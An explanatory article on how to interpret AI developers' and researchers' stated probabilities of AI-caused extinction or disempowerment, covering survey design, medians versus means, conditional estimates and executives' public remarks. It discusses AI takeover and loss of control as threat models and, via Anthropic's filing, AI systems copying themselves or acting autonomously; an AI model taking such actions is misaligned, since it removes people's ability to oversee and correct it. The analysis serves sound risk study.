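# What AI developers who call catastrophe unlikely say when asked for a probability, and whether it is enough to require care

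## What it means to give a probability of AI catastrophe

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence think it could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Many of them add that they do not expect this to happen. A developer might say, "I don't think AI will destroy us," and then answer "Maybe five percent" when asked for a number.

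The second answer is consistent with the first, though it can sound like a retraction. A person who gives catastrophe a 5% chance thinks there is a 95% chance it won't happen, and people often say "I don't think so" when they are less sure than that. But a listener can't tell from the first answer how likely the person thinks catastrophe is, which is what the listener would most want to know. Someone who puts the chance at 0.001% could use the same words as someone who puts it at 30%.

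When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability, she replied that she was an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. *What is "p(doom)"?*, on the explanatory site AISafety.info, recounts this exchange and notes that "I'm optimistic" may mean below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at the developer Google DeepMind, declined to give any number. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that she called such estimates "just guessing" but also said that the risk is "not zero".

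### Credence in something that can happen only once

The developer's 5% is a credence, or how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability. Philosophers commonly model opinion this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes.

A credence differs from a frequency, which comes from counting cases. An insurer can count how many houses in a thousand burn down each year. Nobody can do the same for extinction, because humanity has never died out, and anyone alive to count would necessarily find that. Yet people often hold opinions of varying confidence about one-off events. AISafety.info uses the example of a match between two teams that have never met. A spectator can still think that team A has a 20% chance of winning, and would then be willing to bet against it at odds of 4 to 1. In general, a credence *p* corresponds to fair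 odds of (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1 against, so the developer's 5% comes to 19 to 1.

Bets are a poor way to find out what someone thinks about extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* make a similar point, that a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for an event nobody could verify. A developer can instead compare the chance of catastrophe with the chance of blindly drawing the red ball from a bag of twenty balls, only one of which is red. If catastrophe seems more likely, the developer takes out white balls, and if it seems less likely, the developer adds them. When the developer can no longer say which is more likely, the share of red balls in the bag is the developer's credence.

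This procedure cannot show whether the credence is reliable. Forecasters usually earn trust through calibration, the match between their stated confidence and their record. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person gives 17% to hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happen. AI catastrophe has no comparable set of past cases. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

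*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not act on figures that come from no validated model or method. That is a serious objection to treating 5% as a measurement of the risk, but a weaker one to treating it as a report of what the speaker thinks. What the speaker thinks matters a good deal in judging how careful the speaker ought to be.

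### Four things a figure depends on

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause catastrophe. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, drawing on the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularizing it. A p(doom) can be high or low, although the word "doom" suggests something inevitable.

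The term "p(doom)", meaning the probability of AI catastrophe, has no agreed definition. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the meanings in use: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die soon after someone builds an AI of human-level generality, or that we die soon after someone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). He recommends dropping the term. A less drastic remedy is to specify four things before comparing two figures: the outcome, the time span, any condition the estimate depends on, and whose AI the speaker has in mind.

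The outcomes that people call catastrophic differ enormously in severity. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated 24 kinds of AI risk, and for 18 of them they put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 at more than 10% under business as usual. That meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an event that killed nobody could qualify. Harford, an economist writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, describes a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030 at under 0.5%. The two estimates come from different forecasters, so they aren't directly comparable, but a death toll a thousand times as high could account for much of the gap.

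Even "existential catastrophe" covers very different futures. Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can share a p(doom) although one pictures everybody dead and the other pictures a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and people live rather well. A commenter under King's essay imagines the reverse case, in which two people both think humanity will very probably lose power over its future, but one gives 90% and the other 5%. The one who says 5% is counting only extinction and thinks the loss of power is worth accepting.

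In 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, published separate figures for separate outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets them out: 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% for an AI takeover, and 11% that most humans die because of a takeover. A headline writer could accurately quote either 46% or 11%, depending on the outcome chosen.

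The time span is easier to state, but it can be lost just as easily when a forecast is repeated. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times article on his remark, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), has "within the next decade" in its text but "this decade" in the summary at the top. The first phrase covers the years to 2036, but the second covers only about four years, so it makes the forecast much more alarming than the one Hubinger gave.

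The probability of catastrophe can only grow as the period it covers gets longer, and it grows quickly. Someone who gave catastrophe a 10% chance in each decade, provided humanity had survived until then, would have to give it about a 65% chance over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The estimates of Justin Helps, a science educator rather than a developer, rise more steeply. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, he tells Shapira that he puts the chance at only 5% by 2040 but at 70% by 2100, because he doubts that sufficiently capable AI is close.

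A probability may also depend on a condition, which the speaker may not state. Helps's estimate rises to about 95% on the narrower question of whether an AI able to kill everyone would do so. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years, but only on the assumption that there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Quoting his figure without that assumption would misrepresent his claim.

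A small change of wording may make a probability conditional. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) took a question from a survey of AI researchers, added the word "unimpeded", and put it to the audience of an event at Harvard. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, far above what the AI researchers had said. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the added word, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

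A developer may put the probability of catastrophe at 5% because they expect a great deal of precaution, including their own. A reader replying to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* observed that some optimistic forecasts surely assume that governments will restrain the technology. If so, one cannot use those forecasts to argue that restraint is unnecessary.

Finally, a speaker may mean all AI or only their own company's systems. Hubinger wrote about AI in general. A leaked copy of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing reportedly warned that the company's own work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Suppose a developer gives 5% to a catastrophe from any AI, and thinks that five companies are equally likely to cause it and that only one of them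 would. The figure for the developer's own company is then 1%, or less if the developer thinks it is more careful than its rivals. The developer could honestly give either figure, depending on whether the question is about the whole industry's responsibility or the company's.

### How one person can truthfully say 2% and 20%

Take an invented engineer at an AI company. She thinks that there is a 10% chance of anyone building superintelligence by 2040. If someone does build it by then, she thinks that there is a 20% chance of human extinction by 2040 as a result. To keep the sum simple, say that she sees no chance of AI causing extinction by any other route. Her overall credence is then

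0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.02.

Suppose a journalist asks an AI developer, "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040?" and she says 2%. Another journalist asks her, "If someone builds superintelligence by 2040, what is the chance that it causes human extinction by then?" and she says 20%. The second journalist's article would appear to describe a much more worried person than the first's.

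Now suppose she sees a run of impressive new models and comes to think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Her first answer rises from 2% to 10%, although she thinks superintelligence would be just as dangerous as before. So someone may give a low unconditional probability because they are confident the technology is safe or because they doubt it will arrive, and a listener cannot tell which without the breakdown.

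If her employer is trying to build superintelligence, the 20% looks more relevant than the 2% to how careful she should be. A drug company deciding whether a new medicine is safe enough to sell does not lower its estimate of the danger to patients because the medicine may never work well enough to reach them.

### Median and mean

Figures from groups also need care because the median and the mean can differ widely. If seven developers answer the same question with 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum, 98, divided by seven, or 14%. If the most worried developer moves from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 19% and the median stays at 5%.

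The median is the better guide to what a typical member of the group thinks (nobody in this one puts the risk at 14%), but it doesn't show the spread. Six of the seven put the risk at 1% or more, and three put it at 10% or more. Those counts matter if a person has to take precautions once the risk passes some level.

Journalists sometimes confuse the mean with the median. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives 5% as the "mean prediction" of a large survey of AI researchers. In the survey itself, Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 5% was the median and the mean was 16.2%.

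### Why a small credence can matter

A duty of care is a legal or moral obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It covers risks as well as expected harms. A driver approaching a blind bend must slow down even if they correctly believe that the road beyond it is empty nineteen times out of twenty.

So a developer who says "I don't believe it will happen" may still have to take precautions, as the driver may. That also depends on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome it would be to guard against. Courts and safety regulators have tests for weighing these factors, some of them numerical. The experts who rated the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned the most responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their opinion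 does not create a duty, but it suggests who may have one. When developers say that AI will not end in catastrophe, is the probability they still give to catastrophe usually high enough to require precautions?

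## What AI researchers answer in surveys

The best-known evidence on how probable AI researchers usually consider catastrophe comes from AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, which asked researchers much the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents publish papers about AI, but only some work for the companies that train the most capable models, so the surveys are a better guide to the field as a whole than to frontier developers.

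People who cite these surveys usually cite 5%, the median answer to the main question in 2023. The median in a newer round was 10%, which is probably a rather small change even though the figure doubled.

### Whom AI Impacts invited

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts wrote to authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team contacts every author whose address it can find and does not pick out experts itself. Someone who has published one paper on image recognition therefore gets the same invitation as a famous specialist in AI safety. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50.

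AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, and 738 took part, around 17% of those invited. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 researchers and heard from 2,778, or 15%. In the latest round, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed the answers of 1,580.

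With response rates this low, worried researchers might have been more likely to take part. Scientific American criticized the 2023 survey in an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had thought very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

### The four questions

The oldest question, which AI Impacts has used since 2016, concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents are to assume that such machines will exist and divide 100 percentage points among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A respondent who doubts that anyone will ever build such machines can therefore still put a high number on the worst outcome, like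 the engineer who said 20% when a journalist asked her to assume superintelligence.

The other three questions do not contain that assumption. Each asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ in the cause and the time span:

- In the main question, the cause is "future AI advances" and there is no time limit.
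- In the loss-of-control question, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
- In the 100-year question, the cause is the same as in the main question, but the catastrophe must happen "within the next 100 years".

Every respondent in 2023 got the oldest question and, near the end, one of these three, chosen at random. About half got the main question and about a quarter got each of the others, so the main question has only 1,321 answers in a survey of 2,778 people. At least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question, though some readers took the 1,321 figure to mean that most researchers had refused to answer.

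The main question covers everything that the other two cover. Anyone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe within a century must give at least 5% to catastrophe at any time. Anyone who gives 5% to catastrophe through loss of control must also give at least 5% to catastrophe from AI in general, which includes other causes, such as people using AI as a weapon. The main question should therefore get the highest answers.

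### The answers up to 2023

The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median answer to the main question was also 5% in 2022 and 2023, and the mean in 2023 was 16.2%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people who got this one should have held much the same opinions as those who got the main one. If so, nearly nine-tenths of the average probability of catastrophe falls within the next 100 years (14.4 ÷ 16.2 ≈ 0.89), and respondents do not seem to be thinking mainly of the remote future.

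The loss-of-control question had a median of 10% in both years, higher than the main question's, even though it covers only one of the routes to catastrophe that the main question allows. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently made some difference to the answers.

The difference between the two questions may be smaller than their medians of 5% and 10% suggest. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report in the journal version of the 2023 paper that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 38% is for the oldest question, and IFLScience quotes a range from 41.2% to 51.4% for the other three. The 51.4% must be for the loss-of-control question, because a median of 5% means that at most half of the respondents answered 10% or more. So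 between 41% and 50% of respondents gave at least 10% on the main question, and slightly more than half did on the loss-of-control question.

### Why the median doubled in 2024

AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 round in September 2026. Portfolio reports that answers to the main question now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. For the 1,489 answers to all three wordings together, it reports a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the same answers.

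The median doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. This can happen because people answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and hardly anyone says 7%. The median is therefore one of those round numbers, and it can shift to the next one when a few people change their answers.

The median in a survey can double even if only a few researchers change their answers. In an invented survey of 100 researchers, 20 answer 1%, 36 answer 5%, 26 answer 10% and 18 answer 50%. More than half answer 5% or below, so the median is 5%. The mean is 13.6%. If seven of the researchers who answered 5% switch to 10%, only 49 are left at 5% or below, so the median doubles to 10%. The mean rises only to 13.95%.

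The real survey was close to such a tipping point in 2023. Weighting the three wordings by how often AI Impacts assigned them puts the share of all respondents who gave at least 10% that year between about 44% and 48%. In 2024 the share was 51%. This rise of three to seven percentage points is a better measure of the change in opinion than the doubled median. Some of the rise may not reflect a change in opinion, because the respondents were not the same people and a smaller share of those invited took part.

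The same clustering on round numbers could have hidden earlier changes. The median on the main question stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, although AI Impacts widened its pool of researchers and ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI in that time. Opinion might have shifted a good deal that year without moving the median to the next round number.

The median does not follow researchers' expectations about the speed of progress very closely either. AI Impacts also asks when there will be a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence exists. Portfolio gives the dates as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date moved most between 2022 and 2023, by twelve years, but the median risk did not change. This may be because the main question has no time limit, so a catastrophe counts the same whenever it comes. Earlier arrival should raise the answer mainly among respondents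 who think it leaves too little time to make the technology safe.

### How many researchers think catastrophe unlikely but possible

Quartiles are more useful than medians or means for judging how many people think catastrophe probably won't happen but give it a chance well above zero. Hanania shows a chart from a December 2024 survey that he does not name, but its date, outcome and median match the AI Impacts round. The lower quartile of the answers was 1% and the upper quartile was 25%.

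So at most a quarter of the respondents gave catastrophe a chance below 1%, including those who answered zero, and at most a quarter gave it a chance above 25%. At least half therefore answered from 1% to 25%, and all of them could reasonably say "I don't think it will happen".

Most of the respondents agree that catastrophe is less likely than not, and most also decline to call it practically impossible. Hanania draws a gloomier conclusion from the chart, that the field cannot agree on anything. That is fair if the aim is to find out how dangerous AI is, since 1% and 25% cannot both be good estimates. One of Hanania's readers remarks that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance would call for much the same response, an effort to make the chance much smaller.

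Many optimists also saw a sizeable risk in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Researchers' answers to the main question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models from 33 developers the same question. Their median was 10.0%, which matches the researchers' latest median, and nine-tenths of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. People have begun to use models as substitutes for respondents in other surveys, but doing so here would be a mistake because it would miss most of the disagreement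 among researchers, including nearly everyone who thinks the risk is tiny.

### What respondents may have had in mind

The survey question covers both human extinction and severe disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses power over its future without dying out, so a headline that reports a "5% chance of human extinction" goes beyond what researchers said. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover outcomes that would effectively be the end of humanity even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how a respondent's 5% divides between the two. Grace says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. Several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers she has met often seem more concerned about things other than extinction.

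Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents to the 2024 survey thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, for example through faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 46% thought the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

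That 3% is compatible with the 10% because the two questions measure different things. A person can worry most about something likely, such as faked videos, and still think there is a 10% chance of something far worse.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer survey of 103 researchers, which the publication Cybernews conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. The researchers had to choose one description of AI's long-term effect on humanity rather than give probabilities. A very good or fairly good effect was chosen by 48.5%, and an extremely negative one by only 9.7%. Someone who thought catastrophe had a 10% chance and a good future 70% would rightly choose "fairly good", as would someone who thought catastrophe impossible. The answers therefore show which outcome researchers expect, but not how likely they think the others are.

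The same researchers also rated how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of them, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% not plausible at all. The sample is small, and "plausible" has no agreed numerical meaning.

A researcher can give catastrophe a substantial probability without wanting AI development to slow down. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% favored more research on AI safety. Asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a faster one. Since 51% gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and only 34% chose a slower pace, at least about 17% of all respondents must have put the risk at 10% or more without choosing a slower pace.

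### Two expert panels from 2026

The AI Impacts figures predate most of the recent progress in AI. Two expert panels are more recent, but they concern less extreme outcomes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT study from June 2026, surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. The experts rated likelihood only for risks within their own expertise, so each figure comes from only some of the 272. The study gives no single figure for AI as a whole.

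NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reports the result as a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm. That sounds like the AI Impacts median, but the outcome here is far milder, since $100 billion in financial losses can be enough. The arithmetic is also wrong. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks are surely not independent (a single cyberattack could count under several headings), so the implied chance is lower. But it cannot be lower than the largest individual figure, which is above 10%.

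All 272 experts also chose the three risks that worried them most up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice but appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by the centralization of power on 23.5%. Even people who study AI risk professionally do not agree on where harm is most likely to come from.

The other panel belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median forecaster in each group expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Two more democracies becoming authoritarian would be grave for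 the people living in them, but it might be reversible and would fall well short of human extinction or disempowerment, so the 25% figure should not be treated as a p(doom).

The institute's forecasters also disagreed about how soon governments will restrict dangerous AI models. Some saw an early sign of such restrictions in the decision by the AI company Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from general release. Others thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. Either belief could lower a forecaster's estimate of harm.

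The table sets the figures side by side. Unless it mentions a condition, the probability is unconditional.

| Survey or panel | Outcome | Time span | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Extremely bad effect, e.g. extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | None | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same as in 2016 | None | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
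| AI Impacts, 2022 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control | None | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same as in 2016 | None | Median 5%; 38% of respondents at 10% or more |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment through loss of control | None | Median 10%; 51.4% of respondents at 10% or more |
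| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The three disempowerment questions combined | None or 100 years | Mean 18.2%; 51% of respondents at 10% or more |
| MIT panel, 2026 | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, if safeguards do not improve | To 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
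| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Two more of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | To 2040 | Roughly 25% |

### The people who build the most capable models

The opinions of frontier developers matter most for a duty of care, but the AI Impacts surveys probably include too few of them. Portfolio reports the survey team's explanation that AI Impacts finds respondents through papers published at six venues, where the leading companies have been publishing less and less. An engineer training an unreleased model may have no recent paper, in which case she isn't invited to take the survey.

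Including more of these people could raise or lower the figures. They see new capabilities first, which could make them more worried, but they have also chosen to do the work, and someone who thought it likely to kill everyone might have chosen otherwise. The closest to systematic evidence is a 2023 comparison by AI Impacts of respondents in industry and in universities, which found a median of at least 5% in both groups. However, industry includes many companies that have never trained a frontier model, so the comparison shows only that the figure does not come from academics alone.

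In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him as calling this "ridiculously high". SMARTmania reports that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% and compared it to a coin toss. That estimate is too high to count him among those who consider catastrophe unlikely. Nanda may or may not belong to that group, because he gave only a lower bound.

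An average of these numbers would not represent the view of frontier developers. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, those who agreed to appear mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade acknowledges all of this, and it had released only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The public statements of other employees, such as Evan Hubinger's "greater than 10%" within a decade, have the same weakness, because an engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% has little reason to announce it, while newspapers report a safety researcher's estimate of 10%.

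Claims about what developers in general believe are weaker still. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as the Los Angeles Times reported. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had heard many of those people talk. But anyone who gives extinction a probability above zero can say that AI "could" cause it. His sentence would be accurate whether most of his colleagues gave extinction by 2030 a 30% chance or a 1% chance.

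## Company leaders who expect success but admit a real risk

Several leaders of major AI companies have said publicly that AI might destroy humanity, but that they expect it to turn out well. Excluding those who put the risk near zero, the best known are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Journalists often repeat their estimates but seldom mention when the speaker gave the estimate or exactly what it was an estimate of.

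### Where the figures come from

The press usually attributes a range of 10% to 25% to Amodei. In 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported it as his probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, without saying when or where he gave it. In September 2026, Scribner gave the same range for the vaguer "a catastrophic outcome" and linked to a social media post about the Axios column. In October, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) again applied the range to the destruction of humanity, also without naming an occasion. The three articles' agreement on the numbers is weak confirmation, because one relies on another and none leads back to Amodei's own words.

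Amodei's other figure, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", is easier to trace. He gave it at a summit in Washington in September 2025. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant existential threats, but also social destabilization and severe misuse of AI, so the probability he gives to extinction alone could be well below 25%. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quotes the same remark but takes "the future" to mean "our existence", which makes the forecast narrower and grimmer than the one Mint describes.

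Amodei gave the remaining 75% to a highly positive outcome, which left nothing for a future in which AI neither ruins civilization nor greatly improves it. Most people would give that future at least a few percent, so he was probably offering a rough impression rather than adding up scenarios.

Musk's figure has also changed in the retelling. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has collected dated quotations from company leaders. In September 2023 Musk told US senators that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he estimated a "10-20% chance AI goes bad". Axios later wrote that he had put the risk that AI could destroy the world "as high as 20%", and Scribner wrote "around 20%". They may have meant another occasion, but if they meant the Saudi summit, they reported only the top of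 his range and changed "goes bad" to the destruction of the world.

Pichai described the risk in words on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, saying he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", as Axios reports. At a summit in Paris earlier that year, he had said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless he thinks people will deal with the underlying risk, as he went on to argue.

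When Fortune asked Ibrahim about human extinction in August 2026, she said the risk was "not zero". She added that doing nothing to mitigate the danger would lead "exactly where we don't want to go". So she seems to think the risk depends heavily on what developers do, and she may already have taken some of their efforts into account when she said "not zero".

The Future of Life Institute's collection includes several warnings from Altman and Hassabis but no probability, and neither uses the words "above zero" there. The evidence that they think the risk is above zero is that both signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, as did Amodei and Ibrahim. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. Nobody would sensibly ask for that if they thought extinction impossible, but signing the statement doesn't show how likely they think it is.

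Altman's remarks also need dates, because genuine quotations could present him as either a pessimist or an optimist. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Taken literally, that means a probability above 50%, though the phrasing suggests that he was half joking. By 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superintelligence would "feel impressive but manageable". Scribner reports that in September 2026 he told Axios that, with models becoming superhuman in many ways, "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

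| Speaker | Occasion | Words or figure | Outcome | Time span and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Original occasion unclear; in the press by 2025 | 10–25% | The destruction of humanity in some reports, "a catastrophic outcome" in another | None given |
| Dario Amodei | Summit in Washington, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly", which includes severe misuse and social instability | None given |
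| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Remarks to US senators, September 2023 | "some chance – above zero" | AI kills everyone | None given |
| Elon Musk | Summit in Saudi Arabia, 2024 | 10–20%; later reports have "around 20%" | AI "goes bad" | None given |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | Lex Fridman's podcast, 2025 | "actually pretty high", but "optimistic" | "p(doom) scenarios", undefined | No time span; he expects humanity to respond |
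| Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind | Interview with Fortune, August 2026 | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | No time span; she thinks mitigation necessary |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Signature on the 2023 statement | No figure | Human extinction | None given |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Signature on the 2023 statement | No figure | Human extinction | None given |

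No one in the table gave a time span, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

### A range, "not zero" and no number at all

A speaker who gives a range such as 10% to 25% may be unable to settle on a number, may give 10% to extinction and 25% to a broader set of disasters, or may move between the two ends as the news changes. This ambiguity often doesn't matter when deciding how careful a developer ought to be. For example, if a duty to take precautions begins once the probability of a disaster reaches 1%, the whole range is well above the threshold.

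Amodei's range also fits with his expecting success, since even at 25% the odds against catastrophe are 3 to 1.

A person could honestly call the risk "not zero" whether they put it at one in a billion or at 60%, so the phrase doesn't imply that they have a tiny chance in mind. Musk said "above zero" in September 2023 and "10-20%" the following year. The two answers were about different outcomes, and he may have become more worried in between, but his "above zero" could easily have covered a chance of several percent.

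A refusal to give a number is even less informative, because people refuse for different reasons. One executive may think any figure would be false precision, and another may worry about how the press would report it. Ibrahim gave the first reason and attributed it to being an engineer.

In a case like Ibrahim's, a listener can learn more from what the person does than from what she says about the odds. Ibrahim signed the extinction statement and, Royle reports, still thinks three years later that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Someone who gave extinction a one-in-a-billion chance would hardly do that, so she presumably thinks the risk is large enough to deserve serious attention. Nobody else can tell whether that means 0.1% or 10%. But she has to decide how much caution the risk deserves even if she never gives a figure, and she can't do that without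 some rough idea of its size.

### What Anthropic told investors

The most detailed statement since September 2026 is in the prospectus Anthropic published on October 26, the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. As in the leaked copy, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern.

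CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* presents the warning as one about Anthropic's own technology, as Nolan does. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives the fuller wording, which is more general. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems pose these risks if developers don't build and operate them with enough safeguards and oversight. It added that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponize such systems, or let them copy themselves or act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic did not tell investors how likely the safeguards are to be adequate.

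Anthropic gave no probability, and the prominence of its warning doesn't show how likely it considers the risk. Risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, but Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of them. Companies have a legal reason to do this, since investors who lose money may complain about a risk that was left out. Still, Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), which describes a draft from September, notes that few companies, if any, have ever warned investors about extinction.

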